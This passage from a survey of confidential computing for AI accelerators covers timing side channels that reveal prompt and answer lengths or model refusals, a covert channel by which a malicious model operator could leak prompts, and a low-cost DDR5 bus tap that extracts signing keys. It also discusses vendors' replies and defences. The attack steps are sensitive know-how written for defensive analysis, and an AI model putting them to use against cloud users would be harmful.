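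The commands were encrypted, but the address table and queue headers were in plaintext, so a host can watch the sequence numbers and pointers change and learn when the driver sends a command and how quickly the GPU answers. This could show when a customer's program starts, allocates memory or goes idle, though not what it computes. The researchers therefore want the headers encrypted too.

They also timed all 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the control processor during the life of one confidential VM. These were 453 reads and 3,941 writes, of between 8 and 4,096 bytes. Size made little difference from 8 to 256 bytes, because the fixed overhead of making a request took up most of the time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. An observer could therefore tell a full page from a small update, but probably not 8 bytes from 256.

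The researchers recommend making every request take the same time or adding random delays. Constant time is the stronger defence because an observer who sees the same operation often enough can average out random delays. However, constant time makes small requests as slow as the largest.

It is unclear how much this leak matters. The researchers took their timings inside the driver and did not recover a secret from them. They measured the driver's own transfers, but weights and prompts normally travel through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software. They could not determine whether that path leaks.

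GuardAIn's host can get similar information without such tricks. It launches every run and carries every encrypted prompt and result, so it can observe when a user is active and how long the prompt is. If the model produces one token per run, the host can also count the tokens in the answer. A very short answer may mean the model refused the request.

### Timing one GPU from another

Another customer on the same server may also be able to estimate the length of an answer, without any control over the host. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker and the victim separate GPUs with no direct link between them, but the GPUs shared the memory controller that connects the processor to the host's main memory.

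The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own buffer in host memory and times the reads with the GPU's clock. When the victim's GPU writes to host memory, the IOMMU looks up the addresses in page tables, which are also in host memory. If the victim writes to many different pages, the translation cache overflows and the lookups compete with the attacker's reads, slowing them.

A victim writing at a constant 4 GB per second slowed the attacker's typical read by 80 nanoseconds when it spread its writes over a large region, but had almost no effect when it reused a small one. The delay grew with the number of pages, up to about 24 MB. Turning the IOMMU off removed the signal, and turning it on again restored it. On a server with two processors, a victim on the same memory controller added 336 nanoseconds to a normal read time of 845, while a victim on the other controller added only 0.3.

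Song and colleagues built three attacks on this signal:

| Attack | Best result | Where it was weaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret messages between two cooperating customers | 512 bits at 20 bits per second, with no errors | About 9% of bits wrong at 100 bits per second |
| Estimating the length of a model's answer | Rank correlation of 0.99 with the true length | 0.71 to 0.80 when the model could stop by itself; the attack failed on three of nine new victim processes |
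| Detecting that a model refused a request | Balanced accuracy of 0.955 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.65 and 0.82 on a model with 14 billion; no signal from Mistral 7B, which rarely refused |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the attacker orders the answers by length without error. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on refusals and on ordinary answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

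The successful attacks targeted models that were too large for their GPU, or set up as if they were, so data moved between the GPU and host memory throughout the run. A standard production setup, the vLLM server with the LMCache extension, leaked nothing measurable in four configurations. It also writes to host memory, but in short bursts, and the signal seems to require a sustained average of about 2 GB per second. The last two attacks also required the server's memory to be busy, although the attacker can create that load.

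The researchers tested two defences. Placing customers who distrust each other on different memory controllers almost removed the signal. Having the victim always touch 256 MB of memory, whatever its real needs, cut the attacker's accuracy from 0.96 to 0.47, no better than guessing, even after the attacker had adapted to the defence. They did not measure how much this slows the victim.

They also did not test GPUs in confidential mode. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not the fact that it happened, so confidential mode alone is unlikely to remove the signal. GuardAIn would be a hard target because the model stays in the NPU's own memory, so little data is transferred. For Llama 2, the scores for each token come to about 64 KB, so even 100 tokens per second would produce only 6.4 MB per second of writes.

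### Signalling through running time

GuardAIn's weak point is closer to the first attack in the table, in which the sender cooperates. If the cloud provider is also the model provider, it could write an operator that reads the user's prompt and finishes quickly to signal a 0 or slowly to signal a 1. The host would time each run and collect the prompt bit by bit, without using the encrypted output.

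A token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, so a 100-token prompt takes 1,500 bits. If each run generates one token and leaks one bit through its duration, the model would have to generate 1,500 tokens to leak the prompt, which is the length of a few long answers. Using more than two distinguishable durations would make the leak faster.

Nobody has demonstrated this on GuardAIn, and Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels from their claims. The possibility still weakens the protection against a malicious model provider, because the data provider cannot inspect the encrypted operators. The firmware could release results only at fixed intervals, which would hide small differences in running time, but every answer would then take as long as the slowest one.

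### The DDR5 tap

Chip makers design their chips to resist some physical attacks and rely on the data centre's physical security to prevent others. NVIDIA's threat model covers an attacker who taps the PCIe bus or removes the GPU. It excludes one who opens the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside, which is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. CPU makers also exclude attacks that tap the wires between the processor and its memory, but Chuang's group at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed in 2025 that such tapping has become cheap.

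Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand equipment. The key extraction worked like this:

1. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board that exposes the signals, between a DDR5 memory module and its socket.
2. They changed the operating system so that the protected program's data landed on the one memory channel they could watch.
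3. They flushed the processor's caches to force the data out to memory, and controlled the program's progress so that their recording equipment started at the right moment.
4. They compared the ciphertexts that passed through the interposer.

The comparison works because the processor encrypts memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's older consumer chips avoided this but could protect only 512 MB, while the server version had to cover up to 1 TB.

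Researchers used repeated ciphertexts to extract a signing key from a single signing operation. To sign a message, the program multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number, a few bits at a time, and looks up the result for each group of bits in a table. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries, then saw which entry the program used at each step. This revealed the secret number, which they combined with the signature to compute the key. The machine was fully up to date and passed Intel's attestation as trustworthy.

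The attack also worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential VM's ciphertext. The feature does not protect against someone reading the wires, and the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM.

### How the CPU makers replied

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a notice dated 28 October, confirms the attack but rules out a mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) also still treats such attacks as out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption, so processors already in service will stay exposed.

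This position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre and worries about malware or a remote intruder. It is much weaker when the cloud provider is the attacker, as in this threat model, because the provider has physical access to the machines. Some blockchain networks go further and accept machines from anyone whose hardware passes attestation, and Chuang and colleagues attacked several such services.

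Some of these services now check that a processor is in a known data centre, or accept only listed processors. Intel similarly advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and says that owners can use their machines' attestation certificates to show which machines they control. These checks stop a stranger from passing off a machine at home as one in a data centre. They don't protect against a dishonest data centre, so the customer must still trust the operator.

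### What the tap means for accelerators

A GPU that relies on a confidential VM inherits this weakness even if the GPU itself is sound. Weights and prompts are stored in the VM's host memory before the driver encrypts them for the GPU, and there they are protected only by the deterministic encryption that the tap defeats. The master secret for the GPU's session keys also comes from software in that VM. Chuang and colleagues did not extract this secret, but their attack on AMD's processors recovered other keys from inside a confidential VM.

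A tap on the host's memory would gain much less against GuardAIn, whose host holds only ciphertext made with AES-GCM. With a new IV for each message, identical data produces different ciphertext each time, so there are no repeats to compare. The plaintext is in the NPU's own memory, and how hard it is to reach depends on where the memory chips are:

| Memory | Typical use | What a tap requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
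| Modules in sockets on the motherboard | Main memory of servers | An interposer between module and socket |
| Chips soldered to the accelerator's board | Most graphics cards | Access to solder joints or wiring on the board |
| Chips inside the accelerator's package (HBM) | H100, Ascend 910A | Opening the package and probing the connections inside |

A hobbyist can now carry out the first kind of tap. The last is hard enough that leaving HBM unencrypted is defensible. Dhar and colleagues go a little further and argue that an attacker with physical access cannot compromise the NPU because everything that enters or leaves it is encrypted and authenticated. Their argument holds for a tap on the PCIe bus, but it does not cover an attacker who opens the package or measures the chip's power use (a side channel).

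It is uncertain how well memory soldered to the board resists a tap, because its wires run across the circuit board, where an attacker can reach them without opening a chip package. NVIDIA offers confidential mode on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which uses soldered GDDR7 memory. That card's resistance to a tap depends on whether the GPU encrypts its memory, and how. Integrated accelerators share the host's main memory, so they are as exposed as the CPU.

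Wang and colleagues found that many of the 51 designs in their survey do not encrypt memory, so they cannot resist an attacker who taps it. A buyer comparing accelerators should therefore ask both where the memory is and whether it is encrypted. Encryption needs random IVs or counters to avoid the weakness that the DDR5 attack exploits. CPU makers dropped these because they take up space and bandwidth.

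### Denial of service

The designs for cloud servers leave out denial of service because the host controls the power supply, the network connection and the work queue. It can switch off the accelerator, drop a user's messages or never launch a run. Encryption and attestation can make altered results detectable and keep stolen ones unreadable, but they cannot force the host to run a user's work.

AvaGPU can protect availability because it runs on Arm devices where the attacker controls the operating system but not the secure monitor beneath it. The monitor can still give the GPU to an urgent task. A cloud host has no trusted layer beneath it that could do the same, because the provider controls the hardware.

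Denial of service can still harm users when the threat model excludes it. A host that can see who is connected, how long a prompt is and how many tokens an answer has can block selected users or cut off long answers. To the user, this looks like an ordinary fault. The user can set a time limit, resend the request to another provider, or hold the provider to a contract. A model that controls something urgent, such as a medical alarm, needs a second machine under different control, even if the first one keeps data confidential.
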